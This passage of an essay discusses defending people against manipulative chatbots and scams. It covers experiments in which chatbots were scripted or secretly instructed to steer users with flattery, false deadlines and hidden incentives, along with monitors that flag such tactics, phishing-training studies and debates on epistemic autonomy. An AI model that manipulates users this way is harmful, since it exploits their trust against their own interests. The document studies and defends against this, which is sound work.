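An AI assistant could teach any of these methods, but one proposal would build them into everyday conversations with chatbots. In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) discuss what happens when someone uses an agreeable chatbot for weeks. Her questions may gradually narrow, and she may become more confident without learning anything new. They call this drift, and argue that even accurate answers can cause it, because people take fluent and attentive replies as signs of competence. Drift isn't always harmful, since learning is also a gradual change, but the danger is that people don't notice it.

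Their remedy is to support metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. They identify four moments when a simple routine could help:

| Moment | Cue | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting | The task could have real consequences | Decides what role the chatbot has (tool, advisor or brainstorming partner) and plans to consult an independent source |
| During the conversation | She feels very confident, or the answer seems unusually smooth | Asks for the strongest counterargument, or for the same content in a different style |
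| Over days or weeks | She keeps rephrasing the same question | Pauses, or asks for alternatives and for reasons why her framing might mislead her |
| Before acting | She feels ready and checking seems unnecessary | Makes an independent check in proportion to the stakes, and waits if they are high |

The user can carry out these routines herself or have software do some of the work. For example, she could give a chatbot standing instructions to play devil's advocate, so that she doesn't have to remember to ask. Designers could also require her to write down her own thoughts before the chatbot replies.

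The proposal is mainly about ordinary chatbots and needs some changes to work against a hostile one. If the teacher asks the investment chatbot for the strongest argument against investing, it can give her a weak one and then refute it. The counterargument should come from a separate assistant that acts in her interest.

The cues in the table also vary in how easy they are to notice. After two weeks of praise, she may well feel very confident, but will probably think she has good reason to. A request for $20,000 is much harder to overlook. A protective assistant could watch for events like this and remind her of the rule she wrote in March. It could also count how often she has asked the same question, which she is unlikely to do herself.

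Timing also matters for teaching. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff expect people to be most motivated to learn a skill when they specifically need it. A lesson on false deadlines is poorly timed at half past five on Thursday, but it might work very well on Friday morning, after the assistant has helped her avoid one.

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues present a framework and a research plan, so there are no results yet showing that the routines work. They want researchers to test the routines over repeated conversations and look for ones whose effects last. Researchers would also need to test people without the software, because if it always supplies the counterargument, the teacher may never learn to ask for it. Assistants that teach by asking questions face the same problem, and a later section covers how well they solve it.

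### Individual skill and systemic problems

Even if all this works, the teacher has to take lessons, refresh them, look up firms and keep to her rules, while the company that runs the chatbot and the website that advertised it continue as before. Critics of behavioral policy have long complained about this. The behavioral scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argue that focusing on individuals has led the field astray and drawn attention away from changes to the system, such as taxes and regulation.

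Herzog and Hertwig agree that boosts need to accompany systemic measures, because modern commercial environments are too powerful for policymakers to rely on changing individual behavior. But regulation is often slow, partly because companies lobby against it, and online products change quickly. Herzog and Hertwig therefore see boosts as a first response that protects people in the meantime. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Boosting decision-making skills*, a summary of their review, adds that policymakers should not shift responsibility from companies to individuals. It also notes that poorer people often have fewer resources for the more demanding boosts, which could widen inequalities.

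Boosts also depend on systemic measures in a more practical way. Hertwig and colleagues point out that knowing the value of fresh air is useless in a building whose windows don't open. Similarly, calling her bank back is one of the teacher's best rules, but it works only if someone answers, and she can look up a firm only if a regulator keeps an accurate register.

This answers the charge that boosting must replace regulation, but it doesn't show that governments will do both. Hertwig and colleagues themselves suggest that nudges appeal to governments partly because they avoid a fight with industry, and that they can excuse governments from dealing with the causes of a problem. A video about false deadlines could have the same appeal, because it is cheap, nobody lobbies against it, and a minister can announce it as action on fraud.

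*A reply to Luc Bovens*, their response to the philosopher's commentary on boosting, *Ethics of boost* (2025), suggests one way out. They stress that structural change depends on collective action, and that laws restricting companies "don't just happen; they are fought for!" On this view, people who understand how a company manipulates them are better placed to demand that somebody stop it. That is plausible, but none of the experiments on prebunking or lateral reading described here tested it.

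## The case for combining the two

People who want to combine filtering and boosting would have the assistant protect the teacher on Thursday and help her prepare for later offers. It would explain why whenever it steps in, and withdraw its help as she shows that she can manage without it.

Some protection should stay for good, such as the silent check between her phone and her daughter's, because practice won't teach her to tell her daughter's voice from a perfect copy. The proposal is for tactics that people can learn to judge, such as flattery, false deadlines and one-sided advice.

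Combining the two works only if warnings change what people do while the assistant is running, and if people learn enough from the warnings that the assistant can later stop giving them. Researchers have better evidence about whether warnings change behavior than about whether people learn from them.

### Warnings during a conversation

In August 2026, Poonsiriwong and colleagues published what they believe is the first controlled test of defenses against manipulation in a live, multi-turn conversation with a chatbot. Their system, AI Watchdog, shows a cartoon dog beside the chat window while a language model checks each exchange for five manipulative tactics. When the model detects one, the dog barks and a notice shows the name of the suspected tactic and a question for the user about the message. The system doesn't give a verdict or change the chatbot's words.

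The 150 participants, split into five groups of 30, used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then to research a work presentation. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to manipulate participants at 10 of its 28 turns. For example, it complimented their taste, claimed to remember the smell of the bread, and described one hotel much more warmly than a cheaper one with better ratings.

| Group | Help participants received | Share of steered advice they followed |
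|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 71.7% |
| Prebunking | A briefing on the five tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
| Prebunking with an exercise | The briefing, after which they wrote a manipulative message of their own | 59.3% |
| Just-in-time warning | A notice they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Just-in-time warning with a reply | A notice they had to answer in writing before going on | 63.0% |

Only the group with the dismissible warning differed significantly from the control group. In the control group, 15 of the 30 people chose the worse hotel, compared with 4 of the 30 who got this warning.

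Yet people hardly ever pointed out the manipulation. Every message had a flag button, but the median participant in every group flagged none of the ten manipulative turns. People went along with flattery, the most effective tactic, 77% of the time and flagged it only 4% of the time. This is awkward for the combined position because if a warning changes what people do without helping them recognize the tactic, they may be just as exposed once the warnings stop.

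The small groups limit what the experiment can show. Judging from how much people varied, a 95% confidence interval for the 18-point drop runs from about 8 to 28 points, so the dismissible warning probably helped, but by an uncertain amount. With 30 people per group, an experiment like this has about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points, but only about a one-in-six chance of detecting one of 5. The 12-point drop after prebunking was not significant, but prebunking may still have had an effect, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues say a larger sample might resolve the question in either direction. The 9-point gap between the dismissible warning and the one that demands a reply was not significant either, so the experiment doesn't show that the dismissible warning is better.

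The detector had definitions of the five tactics in the script but had to find them in the conversation itself. For the average person in the dismissible-warning group, it missed about one of the ten planned manipulations and gave four warnings when the script called for no manipulation. Although about a third of its warnings were therefore off script, people still followed less of the steered advice. However, they had little to lose by ignoring the chatbot, since the trip to Paris was hypothetical.

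### Revealing the hidden aim

The DISARM experiment (Smith et al., October 2026) was larger, with 488 participants. They asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they had picked from a short list. The chatbot had secret instructions to push them toward something harmful, such as high-risk decisions if they asked about managing money. About half of them got DISARM's disclosures. After the chatbot's third reply, a mandatory notice warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative and showed them how the interface worked. From then on, a small tag under a reply named the kind of pressure in it, and they could click to see the exact words, the tactic and the hidden incentive.

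On a scale from 0 to 100, people's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points toward the chatbot's goal without the disclosures and 3.3 points with them, a 78% reduction. Adjusted for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

However, DISARM didn't have to detect anything, because the chatbot planned which tactic to use and which hidden incentive to serve before each reply, and the interface displayed that plan. The company behind the teacher's investment chatbot would be unlikely to share such plans with her assistant. Smith and colleagues also tried using a language model to label replies from the text alone, but gave up on it. When two of the researchers labeled 100 replies, they agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11.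 The 78% is therefore an estimate of what disclosure could do with perfect detection, and a product that had to infer the tactics and incentives from the text might do much worse.

The experiment also can't show whether the disclosures made people more discerning or just more distrustful. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so there was no honest advice for the interface to flag by mistake. People who saw the disclosures fairly rated this chatbot as less ethical and less reliable, but they might have reacted the same way to a mistaken tag on good advice. By the end of the study, after the researchers had revealed the manipulation, trust in AI assistants in general had fallen in both groups.

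The study also didn't test which part of DISARM worked. It tested the tags, explanations and summary only together, so a warning alone might have worked as well. This matters because explaining each intervention is supposed to be how users learn from the protection.

Neither study ran an unaided test. AI Watchdog's prebunking groups came closest. They had no help during the conversation, but they had read the briefing only minutes earlier.

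### Turning a warning into a lesson

One way to teach through warnings is to attach lessons to them. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (Qu, Singh et al., 2026) describes an email system called CyberGLA that does this. Its detector checks a suspicious message for signs such as a mismatched sender, a disguised link or alarming language. An AI coach then explains what the detector found and recommends a short lesson on that technique. Someone who keeps getting urgent payment requests gets more practice with those. The teacher could get her Friday-morning lesson on false deadlines this way.

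There is little evidence that CyberGLA teaches people anything. In a pilot study, 18 students trained with it for half an hour, 18 used a commercial course and 15 had no training. On a 25-question quiz immediately afterward, the CyberGLA group averaged 93.3%, the commercial course group 85.3% and the untrained group 82%. Qu and colleagues claim an improvement of 20–25%, but the CyberGLA group scored only 8 points higher than the commercial course group and 11 higher than the untrained group, a difference of two or three questions. The researchers didn't test the students beforehand or check what they remembered later. Answering questions about phishing is also easier than noticing it when busy.

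### Cognitive forcing

A user can get past a dismissible warning with very little effort, but a cognitive forcing design makes her pause, answer a question or commit to a judgment before going on. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs make doctors reconsider a first impression.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested different ways of presenting advice from AI. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants saw each suggestion straight away with an explanation. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or choose their own answer first.

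People in the three forcing groups relied less on wrong suggestions than people who got the explanations immediately. Buçinca and colleagues think this is because people rarely study each explanation and may treat having one as a sign that the AI is competent. Participants in the forcing groups still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. Forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others, and participants gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most.

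Forcing people to write a reply brought no clear benefit in the AI Watchdog experiment, but the groups may have been too small to show one. Timing could also matter. People in the meal experiment could think before they saw the AI's suggestion, whereas AI Watchdog's users had already read the manipulative message when they had to respond. Any text would unlock the chat, so they could type "ok" and carry on. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing might have used up attention people needed for judging the message, or led them to justify a choice they were already leaning toward, but they didn't measure either effect.

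Friction seems to help more when a deceived person is likely to get the task wrong. *URL Inspection Tasks* (Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with links in emails. In one version, a user who clicks a link must type the name of the site it leads to before the page opens. If the link leads to "paypai", she will probably type "paypal", and the mismatch triggers a warning.

In the main experiment, 1,573 Americans played employees working through an inbox. Those with no help fell for 74% of the phishing emails. The rate fell to 57% with a page that asked them to confirm the address, 61% with a puzzle that had them drag the parts of the address into place, and 35% with the inspection tasks. The puzzle required effort too, but nobody could get it wrong, so it never revealed a misunderstanding.

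The tasks may also have made people more suspicious. They reported 16.9% of the legitimate emails with links, compared with 8.6% in the control group, although Lain and colleagues say this difference was not significant. Even counting these false alarms, d′ rises from about 0.7 to 1.3, so people got better at telling phishing from legitimate email while they had the tasks. The improvement might not last without them. Lain and colleagues note that people who use tools designed to teach them about web addresses can do worse again once the tool is gone.

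### Withdrawing help as skill grows

Fading comes from research on how people learn to solve problems. In *From Example Study to Problem Solving*, Renkl, Atkinson and Maier proposed giving learners a complete worked example, then examples with more and more steps missing, and finally a whole problem. One version removes the last step first, so the learner finishes a solution someone else started.

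An assistant could explain manipulation to the teacher in the same way. When she first gets a message with a false deadline, it would name the tactic, say what the sender gains, suggest how to check the claim and conclude that she shouldn't pay. For the next one, it would leave the conclusion to her. Later she would also have to work out how to check the claim, and eventually she would get the message without any help.

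Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill (2003), in *Transitioning From Studying Examples to Solving Problems*, write that fading reliably beats the usual method of pairing a complete example with a complete problem, at least on new problems similar to the ones people practiced. That limit matters here because scammers can make their messages as unfamiliar as they like.

The help also has to change because beginners and experienced people learn best in different ways. Renkl and Atkinson explain in *Structuring the Transition From Example Study to Problem Solving* that studying worked examples is very effective at first, but solving problems works better later. Help that suits a novice can therefore hold back someone more skilled. Without a warning on her first day, the teacher might have lost $20,000. But if the assistant still announces every false deadline before she has had a chance to notice it, she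 loses the practice she now needs.

Designers can also fade feedback by delaying it as learners improve, a change described in LearnLab's *Fading*. The assistant might at first tell the teacher immediately whether she was right about a practice message, and later save the answers for a weekly review.

This research took place in lessons, where a wrong answer has no serious consequences and nobody is trying to trick the learner. Tutoring experiments, which a later section covers, have the same limitation. When real money is at stake, the assistant needs a way to let the user practice without risking a financially ruinous mistake.

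### A fading rule

A rule for the teacher's assistant could have four levels:

| Level | What the assistant does with a suspicious message |
|---|---|
| Full warning | Names the tactic, highlights the words, explains what the sender gains and suggests a check |
| Hint | Says only that the message deserves a second look |
| Question first | Asks whether she would act on the message and why, then gives its own view |
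| Silence with a safety stop | Says nothing, but holds any payment over $500 to a new recipient until she has checked it independently |

The safety stop runs at every level and is the only part that still runs at the last one. The assistant should sometimes ask the question about honest messages too, because asking it only about suspicious ones would reveal the answer.

To decide when to change levels, the assistant gives her sets of ten manipulative and ten honest messages, which she judges without help. The honest ones should include real deadlines and worried relatives. It then follows these conditions:

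- She starts at full warning for every tactic, including any new one.
- If she judges at least nine of the ten manipulative messages and nine of the ten honest ones correctly, she moves one level toward silence.
- If she gets fewer than eight of either kind right, she moves one level back toward full warning. Otherwise she stays where she is.
- If the safety stop catches her about to pay a real scammer, she returns to full warning for that tactic.
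- If she goes six months without a test, she moves back one level, because she may have forgotten the lesson.

Each tactic has its own level, since she may be quick to spot a false deadline but still be fond of compliments.

Testing her on honest messages stops her from advancing by distrusting everything. The imaginary course described earlier only made her more suspicious, and her chance of passing a set afterwards would still be about 1.7%. Someone who judged 95% of each kind of message correctly would pass 84% of the time.

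These thresholds are only illustrative, and the AI Watchdog and DISARM experiments didn't test fading. It is also uncertain how quickly warnings should fade. Studies of worked examples have typically removed one step with each new example, but removing a warning too early could do far more harm than a wrong answer in class.

### Seeded test messages

The rule needs more manipulative messages than the teacher receives. Suppose she gets 1,000 messages a month and 10 of them are manipulative. If two of those use false deadlines, she would need five months to judge one set of ten such messages. The assistant also can't score her reliably on real messages, because it may misjudge them itself.

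It could solve both problems by adding harmless test messages to her inbox. Employers already send staff simulated phishing emails, and a later section covers how well that works. Tests would also make manipulation less rare, which matters because people miss a larger share of rare targets (the prevalence effect). If N is the number of messages she receives, M is the number that are manipulative, and r is the share she should encounter, the assistant needs to add

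t = (rN − M) / (1 − r)

tests. To raise the share from 1% to 5%, it needs (50 − 10) / 0.95, or about 42. She would then receive 52 manipulative messages among 1,042.

Suppose she takes ten seconds to judge each test and another twenty to read the feedback. That comes to 21 minutes a month, and judging the same number of honest messages adds seven more. If the tests cover five tactics equally, she gets about eight a month for each, so she would need at least three and a half months to pass the three sets between full warning and silence. Half an hour a month is worth spending if it prevents a $20,000 loss, but many people won't spend it on a danger they have never experienced.

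The damage to her trust may be greater. About 81% of the manipulative messages in her inbox would come from her assistant. If a filter also removed 95% of the real ones, the assistant would need to send just over 50 tests for manipulative messages to make up 5% of her inbox, and about 99% of those she saw would be tests. She might reasonably start to assume that anything suspicious is another test, and open a real scam to see how she did. A scammer could exploit this by claiming that the message was a security test and asking her to log in to see her score.

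She should agree to the tests beforehand, and the assistant should show her results only inside its own window, never through a link. It should never use a family emergency as a test or ask for a real password. But knowing about the tests may make her look more carefully than usual, so her scores could overstate how well she would do when she isn't expecting a test.

### Will people put up with it?

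Critics argue that people won't keep an assistant that makes them work. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. The low ratings in the meal experiment fit this finding. So does a pilot study of DISARM, in which 12 people tried a version with a detailed panel beside the chat. They rarely used the panel and found the amount of information overwhelming.

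Supporters reply that friction can be brief and rare. Smith and colleagues removed the panel, kept one mandatory notice and made everything else optional to open. Lain and colleagues found that their tasks took about 7 to 10 seconds. In a follow-up with 500 people and nearly twice as many emails, annoyance was similar, and the tasks still reduced successful phishing from 83% to 49%. But that session lasted at most half an hour, and Lain and colleagues recommend using the tasks only sporadically.

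Fading should also make the assistant less annoying over time, because people who learn quickly see fewer warnings. This doesn't help someone who dislikes the tests so much that she never takes them. Under the rule above she would stay at full warning, so the assistant would still protect her with notices she can read at a glance and a stop on large payments, even though it had failed to teach her. She might find even this tiresome and uninstall it.

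### Who profits if the user learns?

The other objection is that a company charging a monthly fee has little reason to withdraw its help. It could set the passing score too high, or keep reminding the user of the scams she would have fallen for. It could call its product a boost for years without any user becoming more independent.

One reply is that a skilled user would still have reasons to pay. At the silent level, the teacher keeps the safety stop and still needs occasional tests and lessons on new tactics. A bank that must refund fraud victims would also have a reason to provide the assistant, since it saves money when customers make fewer mistakes. Neither reply removes the temptation to keep people at full warning, where they see the product working every day.

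It would help more if the monitor were independent. Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that the chatbot's company shouldn't run it and that outsiders should audit it. They also want it to run on the user's own device, because its records could be valuable to a manipulator. In their experiment, people who trusted AI more tended to follow more of the steered advice and report less awareness of manipulation, so a company that collected such data could work out who is easiest to steer. The teacher's test scores would be even more useful to a manipulator, since they would show which tactics she still falls for. AI Watchdog's classifier still ran on the researchers' server, but they chose a model with openly available weights so that a later version could run on the user's device.

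Buyers could also ask a provider to test how well customers judge new messages without the assistant after using it for a year, and to publish the results. A provider that benefits from dependence would have little reason to run this test, so a regulator might have to require it.

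## Which design leaves people thinking for themselves

Testing the teacher without the assistant can show whether she has become better at judging messages, but not whether her beliefs are her own, because she could pass by following rules she has never questioned. Philosophers call a person's control over how she forms her beliefs epistemic autonomy, and they disagree about what it requires. Which kind of assistant respects it depends partly on which account is right.

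### Four accounts of epistemic autonomy

The simplest account is that autonomous people rely on themselves. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on the subject, Matheson and Lougheed quote the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker's description of someone who "takes no one else's word for anything". Fricker thinks anyone who tried to live like this would be paranoid, cognitively impaired or deeply incoherent. On this account, the teacher couldn't rely on an assistant's warning that the fund is a fraud or on the official register. She would have to audit the fund herself. So nobody can consistently use this account to object to filters while also advising her to look firms up.

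On a more forgiving account, she can rely on others and still be autonomous, as long as she controls whom she relies on and what she looks into. Kawall (2024), in *Epistemic Autonomy and the Shaping of Our Epistemic Lives*, treats autonomy as a virtue that people show in selecting their methods and topics of inquiry, and uses it to explain the harm of gaslighting. By this standard, the teacher can hand her messages to a filter if she picked it, but her bank would not respect her autonomy if it forced her to take a course on scams. But she also picked the investment chatbot, by clicking on the advertisement and coming back for two weeks. Controlling her sources can't be worth much unless she knows what she is choosing.

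Other philosophers care more about whether she responds to reasons. In Thomas Scanlon's version, which Matheson and Lougheed quote, an autonomous person may rely on someone else's judgment, but she must be able to give independent reasons for thinking it likely to be correct and weigh it against contrary evidence. A rewrite that deletes the false deadline doesn't meet this standard, because it removes evidence against investing. Assistants that explain or ask questions meet it better, and a bare warning is useful only if she has grounds for believing it.

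Finally, autonomy may depend on good relations with other people. In *Against Intellectual Autonomy* (2023), Levy argues that people think well by thinking with others and responding intelligently to what they say, and that "intellectual autonomy" is a misleading name for this virtue. In *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others* (2026), Carter and Levy keep the term but argue that any autonomy worth valuing requires dependence on other people, and on tools and technology. If they are right, the teacher gives up nothing by phoning her daughter on Thursday afternoon. The chatbot offers her an exploitative relationship, and an assistant that toned down the daughter's frantic warning would damage the good relationship between the two women.

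| Account of autonomy | A rewrite she doesn't know about | A filter she chose and can check | Her daughter's advice | Training in March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on herself | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes if she then judges the offer alone |
| Controlling her sources | Fails | Passes | Passes if she asked for it | Passes if she chose the course |
| Responding to reasons | Fails, because it hides evidence | Passes if she has grounds for trusting it | Passes if she can say why her daughter is worth listening to | Passes if she understands the rules |
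| Good relations with others | Fails | Passes if the provider answers to her | Passes | Passes, but leaves her alone with the chatbot |

The secret rewrite is unacceptable under all four accounts. The accounts differ most on the daughter's advice, which is a failure if autonomy means self-reliance but close to ideal if autonomy depends on good relations.

Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026) suggest in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy* that autonomy consists of several features that come in degrees, including figuring things out oneself and trusting others with good reason. Installing the filter could therefore increase the teacher's autonomy in some respects and reduce it in others, so it may be a mistake to look for a single threshold.

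### Filters as epistemic paternalism

Critics can accuse filtering of epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with someone's inquiry without consulting her, for the good of her own beliefs. Alvin Goldman and Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, two philosophers who did much to develop this idea, defend the practice. Goldman's favorite example is a judge who keeps some evidence from the jury because it is likely to mislead them. He argues that such interference will often be necessary because nobody can personally assess all the evidence on every question. Ahlstrom-Vij adds that voluntary help won't reach enough people, because most people think they are less biased than everyone else. If so, the people who most need a scam filter may be the least likely to install one.

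According to Matheson and Lougheed, the best-known defenses of epistemic paternalism assume that truth is the main goal of inquiry and that we should judge interference by its results. Critics can reject either assumption. If a filter deletes the Thursday message, the teacher won't believe in a worthless fund, but she also won't have a chance to understand how the scam worked, weigh the evidence or notice a mistake. A trial has safeguards that her filter may lack, since jurors know that the court excludes some evidence, and lawyers for both sides can argue about what it should exclude.

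Ahlstrom-Vij himself says that before interfering, we need good evidence that everyone affected is likely to end up with better beliefs. The filter in the earlier example stopped 95 manipulative messages and about 50 honest ones. It probably helps someone who would have believed most of the 95, but someone who would have recognized them anyway loses about 50 honest messages and only saves some time. A company that imposed this filter on all its customers would therefore fail the condition.

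Defenders of filtering can reply that the manipulator interfered first. The scammer invented the six o'clock deadline to stop the teacher from inquiring, so a filter that blocks his message gives her back the time to think. This is a good reply when the filter is right, but it doesn't apply to the third of the removed messages that were honest.

The charge of paternalism is much weaker if the teacher chose the filter, can inspect what it removed and can switch it off. She has then been consulted, and the arrangement is more like hiring a secretary. Robert Mark Simpson, whose chapter Matheson and Lougheed summarize, argues that people who control information can help inquirers better by consulting them about their interests. A filter could ask her, for example, whether she ever wants to hear about risky investments. But the consent she gives in January covers only what she knows about the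 filter then. If an update in June makes it remove complaints about its own provider, she has not consented to that change.

The off switch causes another problem, because a scammer who has won the teacher's trust will tell her to use it. The easier the filter is to switch off, the less it protects her. She could choose in advance to delay any change to her settings by a day. She then couldn't switch off the filter immediately, but she would have set that limit herself, and she could still have the filter off a day later.

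A filter that silently rewrites messages is much harder to defend, even if the teacher agreed to "scam protection", because she doesn't know there is anything to inspect. It can also mislead her, for example into believing that her daughter wrote only a mild message. Coeckelbergh (2025) doubts that people can be responsible for beliefs they formed involuntarily, under influences beyond their control. If the teacher ignores the mild message and pays, it would be unfair to blame her for not taking her daughter seriously.

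A payment hold keeps the $20,000 in her account, but she can still read every message, look up the firm and believe whatever she likes. It interferes less with her inquiry than filtering her inbox does, though most people would consider it more intrusive. Liz Jackson, another contributor to the collection, doubts that many cases of paternalism are purely epistemic. Rules of evidence, for example, also exist to protect innocent people from punishment. Scam filters have mixed aims too, and the main one is usually to protect savings. When it is, designers can often protect the money directly and leave the messages alone.

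### When delegation is autonomous

People often rely on other people's judgment without feeling that they have stopped thinking for themselves. The University of Oxford's *Epistemic Autonomy* research project page gives the examples of seeing a doctor when ill and a mechanic when the car breaks down. Choosing a good mechanic is part of running one's own life. Gwern's great-aunt made a similar choice when she had her daughter screen her calls.

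Delegation like this is autonomous only if the person can judge when trust is deserved. The teacher doesn't need to know how her filter works, just as she doesn't need to understand her car's gearbox. But she gets less feedback about the filter. She can tell whether her car starts and can ask another mechanic for a second opinion, while she may never find out that the filter deleted an honest offer.

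Suppose she checks the filter by reading 30 messages it removed, of which about 20 are manipulative and 10 are honest. With the skill she had before her course, she would recognize 12 of the manipulative ones and wrongly flag 2 of the honest ones, so the other 16 would look fine to her. She would conclude that the filter is wrong more than half the time, when it is wrong about a third of the time, and she might switch it off. She therefore needs some skill at spotting manipulation to decide whether to rely on the filter, even though the filter was supposed to make that skill unnecessary.

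She can reduce this problem by checking facts she can confirm without having to spot manipulation, such as whether a firm is on the register or whether her accountant sent that reminder. An independent auditor could also publish the filter's error rates. She would then be relying on the auditor, but it is easier to assess one auditor than thousands of messages.

Koskinen (2023) argues that people can rely on AI applications but can't trust them, because the applications aren't responsible agents, and that this reliance is blind when nobody can see how the application reached its result. Koskinen is writing about science, where researchers normally manage their dependence on one another through trust between responsible people, but the great-aunt's case is similar. Her daughter can explain why she turned a caller away, and she has to face her mother if she got it wrong. A filter can't be accountable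 in this way, so the company behind it has to be. Before trusting that company, the teacher should find out who handles complaints, who pays when the filter fails, and whether the company also sells investments.

Delegation may also affect whether a user's beliefs count as knowledge. Tweedt's *Autonomous knowledge*, a review of an earlier book by J. Adam Carter, presents the central claim that knowledge must come about through the person and not be compelled by an external device. An ordinary filter doesn't compel belief, and a user who can examine and overrule its decisions still helps form her own beliefs. It is less clear that someone knows a fund is fraudulent if she believes it only because of a red banner whose reliability she has never questioned.

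### Are boosts morally better?

If boosts are morally better in principle, even a filter that someone chose for herself might seem second best. Critics of nudging say that nudges exploit weaknesses in people's judgment, and so violate their autonomy and dignity. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig (2016), in *Nudge Versus Boost*, argue that this criticism applies less to boosts. A nudge can change what someone does without her active participation, but a boost requires it, so its designers have to be open about what they are doing.

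Openness also makes mistakes easier to correct. Someone who takes a badly designed course may notice and ask for a better one, but people who don't know about a nudge can't report that it has gone wrong. Nudging therefore requires more competent and better-intentioned policymakers than teaching does.

Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig also answer three defenses of nudging. Its supporters say that some nudge is often inevitable, since something has to go first on a menu, but policymakers can sometimes boost instead. Supporters also say that people can easily avoid a nudge, but this doesn't much help someone who hasn't noticed it. Finally, nudges might help people get what they really want, but policymakers seldom know what that is. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig concede that boosts interfere with liberty too, at least in a weak sense, because they are also meant to change how people deliberate. They later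 added that a compulsory school course would restrict students' autonomy, and that parents could use a skill they gained from a boost to steer their children.

Sims and Müller, in *Nudge Versus Boost* (*Economics and Philosophy*, 2018), call the line between nudges and boosts "a distinction without a normative difference". They argue that any definition of a boost that guarantees it is permissible is circular. If we define a boost as something that respects people's agency, we have to work out whether a particular lesson does so before we can call it a boost. If we instead define boosts by how they work, such as by building a skill, the label no longer guarantees that an intervention is permissible. For example, a bank could teach its customers to spot hidden fees in every product except its own.

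The teacher asked for her overnight payment hold, but suppose her neighbor's bank imposed an identical one without telling him. Neither hold teaches anyone to recognize a scam. Hers is morally better because she understands it, agreed to it and can remove it, and calling it a boost adds nothing to that explanation.

In *The ethics of boost*, Bovens (2025) sees no reason why a person who can boost himself by arranging his own nudges can't authorize his spouse to arrange them, for example by planning healthier meals. The person still acts autonomously because he gave her permission. On this view, the teacher also acts autonomously when she authorizes a filter to steer her.

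Bovens extends the argument to elected governments, which is harder to accept, because a citizen who voted against a nudge never authorized it. He suggests protecting such people by requiring nudges to be transparent and easy to resist. A company that turns on a filter by default is even less authorized than a government, since nobody elected it, so its users need these protections at least as much.

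Bovens also argues that helping people understand a risk can conflict with protecting them. A graphic about breast cancer screening shows that among 200 women, four die of the disease without screening and three with it, while three of those screened get treatment they didn't need. A woman who understands this might decline screening and die as a result. Bovens therefore thinks a health agency may want to "boost a bit less to save a few more lives". The provider of the teacher's filter faces a similar temptation. If the provider tells her that a third of the messages the filter removes are honest, she may switch it off and lose her $20,000.

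*A reply to Luc Bovens* objects that the graphic leaves out false positives and the harm they cause, so women would need more information, not less. It also says it is unwise to leave such trade-offs to a medical industry with vested interests, or to policymakers who ignore differences in what people want. A filter company has vested interests too, and the teacher may mind missing honest messages more than other customers do. The company could avoid the conflict by also telling her how many manipulative messages it stopped.

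Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig accept that the labels "nudge" and "boost" can oversimplify, but argue that the words signal different assumptions about people and help policymakers find solutions. This is a fair defense of the vocabulary, but it doesn't answer Sims and Müller's objection to drawing moral conclusions from it, or Bovens's argument about licensing someone else. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig have good reasons for preferring interventions that people know about, take part in and can refuse. Most boosts have these features, but a compulsory course may not, and a well-designed filter can have all three.

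### Moral advisors and Socratic assistants

Philosophers have had a similar argument about software that would help people make moral decisions. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu propose a system that would learn a person's moral values, gather the relevant facts and advise her on what to do. It could tell someone who cares about animal welfare which groceries to buy, and she could still ignore the advice. They argue that the system would strengthen her autonomy, because people often fail to live by their own values when they lack information or reason badly.

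In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers object that the user of such an advisor does too little of the thinking. She supplies her values and accepts or rejects the answer, but the software does the reasoning in between. She may therefore get no better at moral reasoning, and she has little occasion to reconsider her values. They propose an assistant that questions her instead. It would help her check facts, clarify what she means and find gaps in her logic, but leave the conclusion to her.

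The moral advisor resembles a filter that the teacher has set up to match her own wishes. If its settings include her wish for a safe income, it can advise her to turn down the fund, even when she is too flattered to think clearly. A Socratic assistant leaves more of the reasoning to her. A later section covers whether such conversations improve judgment.

Critics of the Socratic design also point out that whoever picks the questions can steer the answers. Socrates himself is open to this objection in Plato's *Meno*, where he claims that he is only questioning an enslaved boy about how to double the area of a square, not teaching him. But Socrates introduces the diagonal that solves the problem, and for much of the conversation the boy just agrees with him.

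An assistant could do the same to the teacher. Neither "How could you confirm that this fund exists?" nor "How would you feel if someone else took your place?" contains a false statement, but they push her in opposite directions. Her bank's assistant might question her closely about outside funds but never about the bank's own. An assistant could also steer her toward "no" without openly recommending it, by stopping as soon as she gives that answer and following every "yes" with another question.

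Supporters can reply that the teacher at least sees each question and can dismiss it, which she can't do with a message that a filter has deleted. But she doesn't see the questions the assistant leaves out. An outside auditor could look for these by giving the assistant pairs of offers that differ only in whether they come from the bank or a rival, then comparing its questions. The teacher could also ask the assistant to question the opposite choice just as hard. If she leans toward refusing, it should ask what she would lose, because an honest offer might be good for her.

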